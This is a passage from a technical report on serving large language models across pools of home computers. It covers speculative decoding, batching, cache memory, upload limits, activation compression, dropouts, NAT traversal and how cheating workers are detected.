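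In *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models*, Cunningham (2026) tested guessing ahead over the real internet, with a round trip of about 80 ms. The first two and last two layers of the model ran on a local gaming card and the rest on a rented cloud chip, so that the raw text never left the local machine. Cunningham used lookahead decoding instead of a draft model. In this method, the large model predicts tokens for several future positions at once, mostly wrongly, and the software saves short sequences that appear along the way. When a saved sequence might fit the next part of the text, the software offers it as a guess.

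This saved very little time. Mistral 7B went from 8.3 to 9.3 tokens per second at best, because each trip yielded only about 1.2 tokens. A 12-billion-parameter model went from 8.0 to 8.7. The benefit depended heavily on the kind of text, as these results for the 7B model with sequences of five tokens show:

| Text | Tokens per trip | Tokens/s (8.3 without guessing) |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 1.43 | 10.5 |
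| Conversation | 1.17 | 8.8 |
| Creative writing | 1.12 | 8.2 |
| Structured text | 1.20 | 8.0 |

Generating structured and creative text became slightly slower because each trip takes longer when it carries 9 to 17 positions instead of one. Cunningham puts the break-even point at 1.15 to 1.20 tokens per trip. Longer sequences produced slightly more correct guesses but took even more time to check.

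The text was identical with and without guessing on all the prompts Cunningham compared, but the recorded scores for the chosen tokens differed greatly. Cunningham attributes the differences to rounding, but they look far too large for that. A fault in how the software recorded the scores seems more likely.

On a slow network, a draft model that gets four or five tokens out of each trip is well worth the memory it uses, even though lookahead decoding needs no second model.

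### When guesses overload the uplink

Chen and colleagues, who developed BloomBee, a successor to Petals, got less favorable results with speculative decoding. It helped on fast links but slowed generation at 250 Mbit/s, an upload speed many homes can't reach. Their formula explains why these results don't contradict Shard.

Each guess adds another activation to every hop. Let *D* be the size of one activation, *B* the number of requests that the pool processes together, *N* the number of candidate tokens per request, *a* the number of tokens that each trip yields and *t* the latency per hop. Without guessing, each hop takes *B* × *D* ÷ bandwidth + *t* per token. With guessing, it takes *B* × *N* × *D* ÷ bandwidth + *t* per trip, which has to be divided by *a*. If computing and drafting times are left out, guessing saves time only if:

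```
bandwidth > B × (N − a) × D ÷ ((a − 1) × t)
```

The top of the fraction is the extra data, and the bottom is the latency saved. With eight candidates, four tokens per trip, activations of 16 KiB and a latency of 50 ms, a single request needs about 3.5 Mbit/s, which nearly every broadband connection can provide. A batch of 32 requests needs about 112 Mbit/s, more than the average upload speed of any of the large British providers that Ookla measured.

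Chen and colleagues used batches of 32 and simulated slow connections by limiting the bandwidth of a data-center network, apparently without adding much latency. At 500 Mbit/s, a transfer took 7 ms, about the time needed to send the data, so guessing could save little waiting time. If the latency in the example above were 1 ms instead of 50, the batch would need 5.6 Gbit/s to break even. Their result applies to large batches on low-latency links, unlike Shard's, which came from serving one user on high-latency links.

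Their software also reduces the extra data. It guesses a tree of alternatives instead of a single sequence, and a small classifier on the first machine removes the least promising ones before they travel further. This cut the data by 60% while keeping 96% of the acceptance rate. For a single request with 20 candidates, such a cut would lower the break-even bandwidth in the example from 14 to about 4 Mbit/s. If the connection is still too slow, the software turns guessing off.

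Continuous guessing needs more bandwidth than this formula suggests, because it never pauses. If a draft model writes a token every 13 ms, each link carries 77 activations per second, or about 10 Mbit/s at 16 KiB each. TalkTalk's average upload speed of 19 Mbit/s would be enough for one user but not for two.

### Models that write several tokens per pass

Some newer models come with their own draft model, an extra part trained to guess the tokens after the next one. This is called multi-token prediction. GLM-5.2 has such a part built in, according to vLLM's *From Day 0 to Production SLAs* (2026), and vLLM's setup guide recommends five guesses per pass. The compressed version of GLM-5.2 reached an acceptance rate of over 80% with the corrected index file.

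If that rate holds for all five guesses, each trip yields 3.7 tokens. If a trip around the ring takes 300 ms, this would give about 12 tokens per second, not counting drafting time. The extra layer could run on the last machine in the chain, which could then send its guesses straight to the first. The layer has 256 experts, so it's probably about as large as an average layer of GLM-5.2, or about 5 GB at 4 bits.

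Built-in prediction has a drawback in long rings. It starts from the large model's final activation for the latest token, so it can't guess far ahead while that token is still on its way. Yu and colleagues explain that after the first guess, such a predictor has to rely increasingly on its own activations, so its accuracy drops quickly. EAGLE-3, a widely used draft method with the same weakness, usually stops at three guesses. A separate draft model like Shard's needs only the text, so it can keep guessing for as long as the trip around the ring takes.

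Diffusion models can speed up the drafting itself. An ordinary draft model guesses tokens one at a time, while a diffusion model guesses a whole block together. DFlash, a method from 2026, does this in a single pass. *GLM-5.3-Flash NVFP4 + DFlash2 on 4× DGX Spark (TP4)* describes running a 320-billion-parameter model with DFlash2, the successor to DFlash, on four of Nvidia's small desktop computers. The model reached 69.3 tokens per second on a coding task.

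Those four computers were side by side, so the result shows how well the guesses work but not how well they would hide internet delay. Faster drafting is mainly useful for text that is already easy to guess. On a 300 ms ring, cutting the draft time from 13 to 3 ms would raise the estimated speed of continuous guessing from 36 to 56 tokens per second at 95% acceptance, but only from 14 to 16 at 80%.

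Some text is much easier to guess than other text. In *MiMo-V2.5 + DFlash speculative decoding on a 2× DGX Spark pair*, a user with two of these computers reports that DFlash made prose generation only 24% faster but made structured output two to three times as fast. Guessing ahead may help agents more than chat users, because agents write a lot of code.

A diffusion model could also replace the large model, and then every trip through the pool would improve a whole block of text. If it wrote blocks of 32 tokens in eight passes, each trip would yield four tokens on average, or 13 per second on a 300 ms ring. It would need no draft model and have no wrong guesses to discard. But each pass would carry the activations of all 32 tokens. At 16 KiB per token, they would take 60 ms to upload over each link at BT's average speed. In a chain of six machines, the five links would add 300 ms to every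 pass and cut the speed to less than 7 tokens per second.

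## Does serving many requests at once make up for slow links?

Serving many conversations at once gives the machines work while they would otherwise be waiting for the network. This raises total output but, unlike guessing ahead, doesn't speed up any single conversation. The memory available for the conversations' KV caches and the upload speed of each home limit the total output.

### Filling the idle time

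Suppose six machines are linked in a ring. Each computes for 10 ms per token, and each transfer to the next machine takes 20 ms. A token takes 180 ms to get around the ring, so one conversation receives 5.6 tokens per second. Each machine works for only 10 of every 180 ms and could use the other 170 ms to process tokens from 17 other conversations. With 18 conversations running at once, no machine is ever idle, and the six machines together produce 100 tokens per second, although each conversation still receives 5.6 per second.

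Hamadanian and Fouladi (2025), in *Glinthawk*, a study of high-volume text generation, give the general rule, with the bracket rounded up to a whole number:

```
batches in flight = (1 + transfer time ÷ computing time) × stages
```

Six batches would keep six machines busy if transfers took no time, but it takes eighteen if each transfer takes twice as long as the computing.

A batch can also contain more than one conversation, because a processor handles several tokens in nearly the same time as one. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *DeServe*, measured how the time for one decoding step grows with the size of the batch:

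| Conversations in the batch | Time per step | Total output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.6 ms | 15 tokens/s |
| 32 | 76.5 ms | 418 |
| 128 | 89.1 ms | 1,437 |
| 256 | 137.5 ms | 1,862 |

Extra tokens add almost no processing time for up to 128 conversations at once. If each of the six machines could process ten conversations at once in the same 10 ms, together they would serve 180 conversations and produce 1,000 tokens per second.

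Mixture-of-experts models gain less from serving many requests at once, because different conversations use different experts. By the earlier estimate for Kimi K3, 200 tokens processed together use about 97% of a layer's experts, so the machines read roughly 26 times as many weights as for one token. They still process nearly eight times as many tokens per gigabyte read. The extra reading matters even less in a chain of home computers, where the network takes most of the time.

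### The price in memory

Every conversation being served needs its own KV cache. For Llama 3 70B, Wu and colleagues put the cache at 1.25 GB per 4,096 tokens. Without network delay, six conversations of that length would be enough to keep six machines busy, and their caches would take up 1.25 GB on each machine. With 18 conversations, that rises to 3.75 GB. With 18 groups of ten conversations, it would be 37.5 GB, more than a 24 GB gaming card can hold.

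The model's 4-bit weights take up about 6 GB on each card, leaving 18 GB per card for conversations. Together, the cards can hold about 87 conversations at once. Each conversation gets a new token every 180 ms, so the total output is about 480 tokens per second, roughly half of what the processors could deliver.

### Do more machines raise the total?

Prime Intellect argued in 2025 that adding machines doesn't increase total speed, even though each one brings more memory. It reasoned that memory limits the number of simultaneous conversations long before computing power does. Even an 80 GB card running Llama 2 13B has room for only 15 conversations of 4,096 tokens. Doubling the number of machines doubles the room for conversation caches, but it also doubles the number of network hops, so twice as many conversations each run at half the speed. If each machine adds room for four conversations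 and each hop takes 100 ms, the total is about 40 tokens per second with either ten machines or a hundred.

Splitting the batch into smaller groups that follow each other through the pipeline doesn't help either, according to the same analysis. A small group takes about as long to process as a large one, so the machines are busier but produce no more. Prime Intellect calculates that a longer pipeline raises peak output only if one pass through the model takes longer than one hop. A pass often takes less than 20 ms, and a hop over the internet takes more than that.

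Hamadanian and Fouladi are slightly more optimistic. They find that output can grow in proportion to the number of processors but no faster, and running separate copies of the model on the same processors could achieve the same growth.

Both arguments hold best when the weights take up a small part of the memory, and they are too pessimistic for a model that barely fits. At 4 bits, GLM-5.3 fills 372 of the 456 GB on 19 gaming cards, which leaves 84 GB for the caches of ongoing conversations. A chain of 38 cards leaves 540 GB, enough for more than six times as many conversations at once. With 15 ms per hop and 20 ms of computing, the time per token rises from 320 to 605 ms, so the longer chain would produce about 3.4 times as many tokens per second in total. Two separate pools of 19 cards would produce only twice as many. However, each conversation on the longer chain would slow from 3.1 to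 1.7 tokens per second.

### Smaller caches, and caches in main memory

Prime Intellect's figures also come from models with unusually large caches. In Llama 3 70B, attention heads share keys and values, and DeepSeek-V3 stores only one compressed vector of 576 numbers per layer. The difference is large:

| Model | Cache per token | 4,096-token conversations in 16 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 0.82 MB | 4 |
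| Llama 3 70B | 0.33 MB | 11 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters) | 0.07 MB | 55 |

DeepSeek-V3 has about 50 times as many parameters as Llama 2 13B but needs less than a tenth of the cache for the same text. For short conversations, memory is therefore a much weaker limit than it was for older models. It becomes a problem again with agents, because they accumulate long texts. At 100,000 tokens, a single DeepSeek-V3 conversation needs 7 GB of cache.

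DeServe, a system built by Wu and colleagues, keeps most caches in ordinary main memory, which has more room. While the graphics card processes one group of conversations, the software copies the previous group's cache out and the next group's cache in. This copying must finish within one stage, so the most it can swap is the stage's duration multiplied by the speed of the card's connection to main memory. At 20 ms per stage and 25 GB per second, that would be 0.5 GB. Each group can use this swapped space in addition to its own, so DeServe can add groups to cover the network delay without shrinking each group to almost nothing.

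They tested it on Google Cloud machines in the eastern and western United States, 58 ms apart:

| System | Output in one place | Output across the country |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM, a standard serving program | 89 tokens/s | 37 tokens/s |
| DeServe without the two techniques | 195 | 138 |
| DeServe with both | 445 | 434 |

In a simulation with a 256 ms delay, DeServe still produced 443 tokens per second. Its two techniques increased throughput by a factor of about three. Its twelvefold advantage over vLLM also includes the large lead it had before using either technique. The result is good evidence that a pool with enough memory can maintain its total output despite almost any latency. It is weak evidence about home connections, though, because cloud machines can upload much faster.

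*Glinthawk* moves the attention arithmetic, as well as the caches, to cheap machines without graphics cards. With three of these machines per graphics card, output rose 5.9-fold. They would have to be in the same house as the graphics cards, because the data has to make a round trip in every layer. For Llama 2 70B, the graphics cards send almost 3 MB per token to these machines, while a pipeline sends 16 KiB per hop.

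### The upload ceiling

More conversations in flight can hide latency because many messages can travel at the same time. They can't hide the time a message takes to upload, since each connection sends only so many bytes per second. Every token has to cross every link in the chain, so the slowest uplink limits the whole pool:

```
tokens per second through the chain ≤ upload speed ÷ activation size
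```

A 20 Mbit/s upload connection carries 2.5 million bytes per second. If each token's activations take 16 KiB, that is enough for about 150 tokens per second, regardless of how fast the processors are or how many conversations they serve. The six-machine pool above had enough memory to produce 480 tokens per second. On 20 Mbit/s connections it would produce less than a third of that, and each of its 87 users would get at most 1.8 tokens per second.

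| Upload speed | Ceiling for the chain | Users at 5 tokens/s each |
|---|---|---|
| 20 Mbit/s | 150 tokens/s | 30 |
| 60 Mbit/s | 460 | 91 |
| 70 Mbit/s (BT full fibre) | 530 | 106 |
| 1 Gbit/s | 7,600 | 1,500 |

The 60 Mbit/s in the table is the typical consumer upload speed, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

The ceiling of 150 tokens per second includes tokens the model reads as well as those it writes, because a prompt's activations cross the same links. If an agent reads four tokens for every one it writes, only 30 of the 150 are output. In DeServe's test, the model read as many tokens as it wrote. At that ratio, writing 434 tokens per second with Llama 3 70B, the model in most of the paper's examples, would take about 114 Mbit/s of upload per link. At 20 Mbit/s, the same system would write about 75 tokens per second.

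Other uses of the link lower the ceiling too. Wrong guesses in speculative decoding use as much upload capacity as right ones. If each machine also sends a backup copy of its result to the user, as Borzunov and colleagues recommend for recovering from failures, the ceiling halves.

Slow uplinks can reverse the advantage of long chains. With gigabit uplinks, a single chain of 38 cards has higher output than two chains of 19 because it has more room for caches. With 20 Mbit/s uplinks, the single chain can't exceed 150 tokens per second, while the two shorter chains can reach 300 together. Each conversation is also faster in the shorter chains.

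### What BloomBee measured

Chen and colleagues' BloomBee is the most direct test of this kind of service at low bandwidth. Using Petals with a batch of 32 conversations, they found that communication took 17.8% of the time in a data center and 56.6% across three US states.

They then limited the links in a data center to various speeds and ran LLaMA-30B with BloomBee, again with 32 conversations. At 20 Mbit/s it produced 67 tokens per second, 1.76 times as much as Petals and 1.46 times as much as Helix, another system for mixed hardware. That is about 2 tokens per second for each conversation, well below reading speed. Home connections would also have more latency than the data center links, so each conversation would probably be even slower.

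LLaMA-30B's activations are 13 KB per token, so a 20 Mbit/s link can carry at most about 190 tokens per second. BloomBee reached about a third of that, partly because uploading a batch took 269 ms instead of the 170 ms expected at the link's nominal speed. It also lost speed because the software split the 32 conversations into only two groups, too few to keep three machines and their links busy all the time.

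Even so, splitting the batch helped. Chen and colleagues report these gains from it alone:

| Link speed | Gain from splitting the batch |
|---|---|
| 500 Mbit/s and above | none (the software turns it off) |
| 250 Mbit/s | 5.3% |
| 125 Mbit/s | 17.9% |
| 20 Mbit/s | 39.5% |

This fits Prime Intellect's argument when links are fast but contradicts it when they are slow. Half a batch takes almost as long to compute as a full one, but only half as long to upload. On a slow link, a machine can therefore send one half while it computes the other. Groups of 8 were worse than groups of 16, presumably because the machines had to read the weights more often for the same number of tokens.

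Another result shows how upload speed limits total output. At 20 Mbit/s, moving 30% of the caches to main memory raised the maximum number of conversations BloomBee could serve at once from 32 to 128, but total output rose by only 14.4%. If all 128 were in use, each conversation would have run at less than a third of its previous speed. Moving all the caches to main memory helped more because it let two graphics cards do the work of three. This removed a hop, which raised output by 21.6%.

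Chen and colleagues also ran BloomBee over the real internet, with an A100 in California and gaming cards in New Jersey and Canada. BloomBee produced 108 tokens per second in total, compared with 89 for Petals and 66 for Helix. The links could carry 280 to 643 Mbit/s, enough for more than 2,000 tokens per second, so upload speed wasn't the limit. Each conversation received a token about every 300 ms, and there were only 32 conversations. More simultaneous conversations would probably have raised the total considerably.

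### Several short chains instead of one long one

Besides keeping each chain short, Parallax, the program by Tong and colleagues, tries to get as many complete copies of the model as possible out of a pool. For every possible number of copies *k*, its planner finds the layout with the fewest stages and gives it a score:

```
score = k^α ÷ (computing time + stages per copy × delay per hop)
```

The exponent α sets how much weight the planner gives to extra copies relative to the speed of each request. After choosing a layout, the planner assigns more layers to faster cards, as far as their memory allows, so that no stage holds up the others. When a request arrives, the software can combine machines from different copies, for example using the first half of one copy and the second half of another if those machines are less busy.

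Tong and colleagues tested Parallax on five RTX 5090 and two RTX 4090 gaming cards in separate data centers, with an average delay of 10 ms between machines. The cards ran Qwen3-32B on requests taken from real chatbot conversations. They compared Parallax with HexGen, an earlier system for mixed hardware that divides the load in a fixed way. In the best case, Parallax completed 0.40 requests per second, 3.6 times HexGen's 0.11. The average gain was 1.58-fold. In one comparison using 8-bit weights, which need less memory and so fewer hops between machines, Parallax completed 0.43 requests per second and HexGen 0.33.

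Requests also finished 1.66 times as fast on average. (The paper gives the times in milliseconds, such as 37.6 ms for an average request, which is impossibly short for a whole reply. They are probably seconds.)

These results support using short chains, but they don't show how well the method would work on home computers. The cards had data-center connections, and seven of them can hold at most two copies of the model at 16 bits, so the planner had few layouts to choose from. A large pool of home computers with slow connections should benefit more, since each additional chain adds upload capacity.

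### Shrinking the activations

Compressing activations raises the maximum output a link allows. Rounding them to 8 bits would double that maximum from 150 to 300 tokens per second at 20 Mbit/s. Chen and colleagues avoid rounding because it changes the numbers that later layers work with. Their lossless method cut the size of LLaMA-30B's activations by a quarter, which raises the maximum by a third. At 20 Mbit/s, the method increased output by 18.4% on its own and by 76.3% when combined with splitting the batch.

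The start-up Pluralis Research aims for a hundredfold reduction. Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues (2025), in *Subspace Networks*, change how the model is trained so that its activations contain less information to send. In a transformer, each layer adds its result to a running vector. Their method forces the layers to add only combinations of the same 40 basic vectors, although the running vector has 4,096 numbers. Forty numbers are then enough to describe everything the layers have added. The rest of the vector comes from the token itself and its position in the text, and the next machine can look that up:

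```
sender:    z = (x − fixed part for this token) × U
receiver:  x = z × Uᵀ + fixed part for this token
```

Here *x* is the activation, *z* is the list of 40 numbers, and *U* is a matrix that all the machines store. If the layers stay within the 40 directions, the receiver recovers *x* exactly.

Ramasinghe and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 64 graphics cards in four regions, over links of 60 to 350 Mbit/s. By compressing the data sent between cards, they trained it as fast as over links of at least 16 Gbit/s. Without compression, training was 13 times slower. For a finished 2-billion-parameter model, they report that compression increased output almost 100 times at 80 Mbit/s. That figure must come from processing many tokens together, because one token's uncompressed activation is 8 KiB and takes only 0.8 ms to upload at that speed. With 15 ms of latency per hop, compression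 would hardly speed up a single conversation.

Later studies contradict the claim that this compression does not reduce quality. In *ResBM*, Aboudib, Brady and colleagues (2026) trained models for longer and found that every extreme compression method made predictions worse. With eight or more stages, the gap between the Pluralis method and an uncompressed model grew to 0.40 to 0.45 nats, a unit of prediction error. This means the compressed model gives the correct next token about a third less probability on average. Their own method, which adds small compressing and expanding networks only where the model is split, had a gap of 0.24 to 0.30 nats. They work for Macrocosmos, a company with a competing method, but they used Pluralis's published code and report that their own method also made predictions worse.

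*Learned Subspace Compression for Communication-Efficient Pipeline Parallelism* (Janson, Oyallon and Belilovsky, 2026) also reports a clear loss of accuracy. According to the paper, the activations don't stay entirely within the chosen directions, so removing the compression after training makes the model worse. The paper's alternative, in which each split learns its own set of directions, came within 1% of uncompressed models on standard tasks. However, the tests covered only models of up to 1 billion parameters, and the example of very low loss used 16-fold compression.

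Pluralis has since applied a similar idea to splitting one long text between machines. *Mixtures of Subspaces for Bandwidth Efficient Context Parallel Training* (Ramasinghe, Thalaiyasingam and colleagues, 2026) reports reducing the data sent between machines by over 95% and training on texts of more than 100,000 tokens at 300 Mbit/s.

A hundredfold reduction would raise the ceiling at 20 Mbit/s to about 15,000 tokens per second and cut the upload of a 10,000-token prompt from 66 seconds to less than one. But a pool can't use this kind of compression with Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3, because a model has to learn to work with it during training. The largest models in these studies have 8 billion parameters, and a single gaming card can run a model of that size. For the large models available today, the realistic options are 8-bit rounding and lossless compression.

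### Work that can wait

A pool that has high total output but is slow in each conversation suits large jobs made of many independent parts. Prime Intellect's three examples are generating training data, testing models, and producing practice attempts for reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model tries each problem many times, software scores the attempts, and training makes the better ones more likely. Epoch AI explains that the attempts can come from a version of the model that is two to five updates old, so the machines that generate them don't have to be fast. More than 800 such machines took part in Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 training run. Prime Intellect's SYNTHETIC-2 project generated training data with models split by layers.

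There is also commercial demand for slow answers. Wu and colleagues note that OpenAI offered a 50% discount to customers willing to wait up to 24 hours.

Many agents working in parallel could also use such a pool, although their reading takes up most of the uplink. A 20 Mbit/s chain passes about 13 million tokens per day. If an agent reads 200,000 tokens and writes 50,000 for each task, the chain can finish about 50 tasks a day, or about 180 at BT's average upload speed. Agents that work on the same files can finish more, because the machines can process the shared text once and reuse its cache.

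However, the tasks have to be independent. Fifty agents can check fifty different programs overnight, but if each agent needs the previous one's result, they have to work one after another, and the pool is as slow as it is for a single conversation.

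## What goes wrong when the machines are real home computers?

The speeds so far depend on every machine in the chain staying on, reaching its neighbors and computing correctly. In a pool of home computers, owners switch machines off, routers block connections, and some members may cheat or read other people's text.

### When a machine drops out

A chain works only while every machine in it is running. If each machine has a 99% chance of staying up through the next hour, the chance that all *N* machines stay up is 0.99^*N*. The 99% figure is generous, since it means each machine drops out only about once every 100 hours. Many people turn their computers off every night, and a game needs the graphics memory that a stage of the model uses. The last column assumes that each machine drops out every eight hours on average.

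| Machines | All stay up for an hour (99% each) | The same, with a dropout every 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 94% | 47% |
| 19 | 83% | 9% |
| 50 | 61% | 0.2% |

The pool of 19 gaming cards will probably finish a short answer before any machine drops out. A 500-token reply takes less than three minutes, and at the better dropout rate there is a 99% chance that all 19 machines stay connected that long. A 50,000-token agent task takes 4.5 hours, which lowers the chance to about 43%. The real figures could be worse because dropouts aren't independent. If the machines were all in one time zone, for example, many would drop out at bedtime.

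When a machine disappears, other members may still have the same weights, but its KV cache is lost, and a replacement can't continue the text without it. In Petals, the user's computer saves everything that each stage receives. If a server fails, the user's computer finds another one with the same layers and sends it the saved inputs in one batch. The new server uses them to rebuild the cache, much as it would read a prompt, while the other stages keep their caches and don't repeat any work. This is better than starting the whole text again, or avoiding caches altogether and rerunning the full text for every token.

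Borzunov and colleagues compared the three methods on a 7-billion-parameter BLOOM model in four stages. They simulated failures by making each transfer between stages fail with a fixed probability. The table gives steps per second, and each step produces one token:

| Method | 128 tokens, no failures | 128 tokens, 1% fail | 1,024 tokens, no failures | 1,024 tokens, 0.1% fail | 1,024 tokens, 1% fail |
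|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start again | 17.1 | 0.18 | 15.5 | 0.48 | not finished in an hour |
| No cache | 3.44 | 3.44 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Petals | 11.4 | 3.38 | 10.7 | 7.76 | 2.17 |

Restarting from the beginning after a failure works badly because generating 128 tokens takes more than 500 transfers. If 1% of transfers fail, the chance that all of them succeed is below 1%. Petals was slower than ordinary caching when nothing failed, and Borzunov and colleagues attribute this to Petals' less mature software.

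A 1% failure rate per transfer means far more failures than a 1% dropout rate per hour. The 19-card pool makes about 220,000 transfers an hour, so at the hourly rate roughly one transfer in a million would hit a dropout. Petals lost no speed even when one transfer in 10,000 failed. But all four stages ran on graphics cards in a single computer, with no limit on bandwidth, so resending the saved inputs took almost no time. Resending them between homes would take as long as uploading a prompt of the same length, or 66 seconds for 10,000 tokens at 20 Mbit/s. The user's computer would also need 3.1 GB of memory to hold the saved inputs of 19 stages at 10,000 tokens.

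With recovery, a machine that drops out therefore causes only a delay, provided that a spare machine already has the missing layers. If two machines hold each of the 19 stages instead of one, the chance that every stage still has a working machine at the end of the hour rises from 83% to 99.8%. This takes twice as many machines, but the spares can serve other conversations until they are needed.

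Each new computer must also be assigned layers to hold. In Petals, servers publish their layers and speeds in a shared directory, and a new server takes the layers with the least capacity. Servers later check whether to switch layers, but because switching deletes a server's caches, they do it only if the pool's total output would rise by at least 20%. Borzunov and colleagues simulated 206 servers on a daily cycle, with 100 to 110 online at the peak and 15 to 25 at the low point. With these rules, total output mostly stayed within 10 to 15% of the best possible. When servers picked layers at random, the pool couldn't form a complete chain of layers most of the time.

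Other systems recover more simply. In Parallax, a missing machine's entries expire from the directory within seconds, and new requests go around it. Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-2 Release* (2025) describes software that dissolves the whole group when one member fails and reassigns the group's work. That is fine for bulk jobs but annoying for a user halfway through a long conversation.

### Getting the weights into the house

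A spare machine is useful only after it has downloaded its layers. Each of the 19 cards holds about 20 GB of GLM-5.3, which takes 10 minutes to download at BT's average speed and 39 minutes at TalkTalk's. The 62 GB of weights on a 96 GB card take between half an hour and two hours. Downloading from another member's home is slower, because uploading 20 GB takes 2.3 hours at TalkTalk's average upload speed.

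Software can avoid this by fetching different pieces from many places at once. *Lattica* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a networking system for AI pools that splits a model into blocks and names each block by a hash, a short fingerprint of its contents. A computer can then take blocks from any member and check that they are genuine. Prime Intellect's Shardcast sends files through a tree of servers, each of which passes on the first pieces while still receiving the rest.

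The download delays a machine's first contribution but doesn't slow the pool afterwards. A computer that keeps the files on disk doesn't have to download them again after a restart. It could also store more layers on disk than fit on its graphics card, so that it could replace any of several neighbors at short notice.

Data caps are a longer-lasting limit. If one conversation runs nonstop at 3.1 tokens per second, each machine uploads about 4.4 GB a day and downloads the same amount, or some 260 GB a month in total. In a busy pool, a machine that fills its 20 Mbit/s uplink moves 432 GB a day, counting both directions, and would use up a 1 TB monthly cap in just over two days. Only smaller activations or fewer hours of service would help.

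### Two routers that wait for each other

Most homes have one public internet address, which the router shares among all the devices in the house through network address translation (NAT). The router lets a packet in only if a device inside has recently sent something to the address it came from. That works for websites, since the home computer always sends the first packet. If two home computers try to connect, each router drops the other side's first packet. Shard got around this by requiring an open port on every machine, which most owners would have to set up by hand.

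Hole punching gets around the problem by timing the packets. Both computers first connect to a relay, a third machine that anyone can reach, and exchange their public addresses through it. They measure the round-trip time through the relay and use it to send packets directly to each other at nearly the same moment. Each router then handles an outgoing packet first and treats the incoming one as a reply. This usually fails with routers that use a new public port for every destination, because the address shared through the relay is no longer correct.

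*Large-Scale Measurement of NAT Traversal for the Decentralized Web* (Trautwein, Ihle and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 4.4 million NAT traversal attempts made in December 2022 across more than 85,000 networks in 167 countries. The attempts used libp2p, an open-source networking library that Petals and Lattica also use. Hole punching succeeded 70% of the time, give or take 7 points, and 97.6% of the successes came on the first try. But the steps before it, finding a relay and learning one's own address, failed in about 29% of cases, so only about half of all attempts from scratch would end in a direct connection. A pool with its own dependable relays should do better. However, the volunteers in the study were probably more technical than most people and may have had networks that were easier to traverse. Yang and colleagues also report a success rate of about 70% for Lattica, in a much smaller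 test.

If each link has a 70% chance of being direct, independently of the others, all seven links in a ring would be direct only 8% of the time. A pool can improve these odds by choosing the order of its machines. A computer with an open port can accept connections from anyone, so it can sit between two that can't. With the machines alternating this way, only about half of them need open ports for every link to be direct.

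The remaining pairs have to send everything through a relay, which is usually slower. In half of the successful cases that Trautwein and colleagues measured, the direct round trip took at most 70% as long as the one through the relay, so the relay had added at least 43%. For about one pair in ten the relay was faster, probably because it had a better route. If 6 of the 20 hops in the 19-card pool each took 21 ms instead of 15, the pool would slow from 3.1 to 2.8 tokens per second. A relay on another continent would slow it much more.

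Volunteers' relays can't carry this traffic for long. Libp2p's relays strictly limit time and data because they exist mainly to help two computers find each other. A 10,000-token prompt sends 164 MB over each hop. A pool would have to rent servers as relays, which is affordable but makes it depend on a few central machines. With rented relays, home routers slow the pool modestly and no longer stop anyone from joining.

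### The slowest machine

Uneven hardware slows a pool serving many conversations more than a pool serving one. In the earlier ring of six machines, each machine computes for 10 ms and each transfer takes 20 ms. If one machine is old and needs 40 ms to compute, a single conversation slows from 5.6 to 4.8 tokens per second, because the extra 30 ms is a small part of each token's trip around the ring. With many conversations, total output falls from 100 to 25 tokens per second, because every token has to pass through the old machine and the other five wait for it.

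The remedy is to give the slow machine fewer layers. Tong and colleagues calculate each machine's share like this:

```
layers on a machine = min(layers that fit in memory, λ × computing speed)
```

The planner raises λ until the shares add up to the whole model, then rounds them to whole layers. For a model with 78 layers, an equal split puts 13 on each machine, while the formula puts 15 on each fast machine and 3 on the slow one. The fast machines then need 11.5 ms per token and the slow one 9.2 ms, so the ceiling recovers to 87 tokens per second. This works only if the fast machines have memory to spare. The planner also can't correct for an owner who starts a video export halfway through, unless the software keeps measuring, as Parallax does.

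A pool can also group machines by speed and location, as Prime Intellect's SYNTHETIC-2 run did. Of that run's 1,253 graphics processors, 736 were in servers with eight H100s or H200s each, so it was only partly a test of home hardware, although it is often described as a crowd of volunteers. Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-2*, the announcement of an earlier training run, describes another method, in which slower workers got problems with a smaller allowance of reasoning tokens so that all workers finished at about the same time. This works when each worker runs a complete model, but not when the machines form a chain, because every machine in a chain has to process every token.

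### Did the machine do the work?

Members who earn rewards have a reason to cheat. They could run a more heavily compressed model, skip layers or return random numbers, and a malicious member could change the text. Commercial services have similar problems. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites tests of companies that offered Kimi K2, in which some companies' tool use matched that of a reference version only 61 to 72% of the time.

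A verifier can't repeat the work and look for identical numbers, because different graphics cards round differently. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) relies on the fact that rounding mostly disturbs small numbers. Every 32 tokens, the worker records the 128 largest values in the model's final activation and packs them into 258 bytes. The verifier runs the finished text through the model in a single pass, like a prompt, and compares the values it gets with the worker's. In honest runs on different cards and software, at most 28 of the 128 values were clearly off. When someone had secretly changed the prompt, at least 67 were off, so a limit of 38 separated the two groups without error.

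For a 13-billion-parameter model, the record takes the worker 0.26 ms and 8 bytes per token, and a check takes 81 ms. This overhead is negligible next to a network delay of hundreds of milliseconds per token. Cryptographic proofs would give stronger guarantees, but one such system takes nearly half an hour of computing per token for a model of the same size.

The original TOPLOC can't detect a worker who writes the text with a small model and then runs the large one over it to produce the right record. Karvonen and colleagues also found its fixed limit too coarse to catch compressed weights. In their method, the worker and the verifier use the same random seed to pick tokens, so more than 98% of an honest worker's tokens match the verifier's prediction. It detected 4-bit weights almost perfectly within 300 tokens, without giving the worker extra work. A second version, which compares compressed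 activations, needed only two tokens. These tests used models of 8 and 30 billion parameters.

In a chain of computers, the verifier must also work out which one cheated. Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-2* (2025) describes an updated TOPLOC that checks only the final result at first. If that passes, all stages get credit. If it fails, the verifier replays the stages in order, finds the first faulty one and withholds that worker's reward. The new version also checks how the worker picked its tokens, which closes the small-model gap. In the run, checking took about a twenty-fifth as much work as producing the outputs. The software issued 37 penalties over four million outputs, and Prime Intellect counts these as false alarms. The run is therefore good evidence that honest workers are rarely penalized, but only weak evidence that the checks catch cheats.

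Verifiers don't need to check every output. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), the technical report on the earlier run, explains that workers don't know which outputs the verifier will pick, so they have to be honest on all of them. If the verifier checks one output in ten, a worker who always cheats has a 0.5% chance of getting through 50 outputs undetected, and the checks add about 0.4% to the pool's work.

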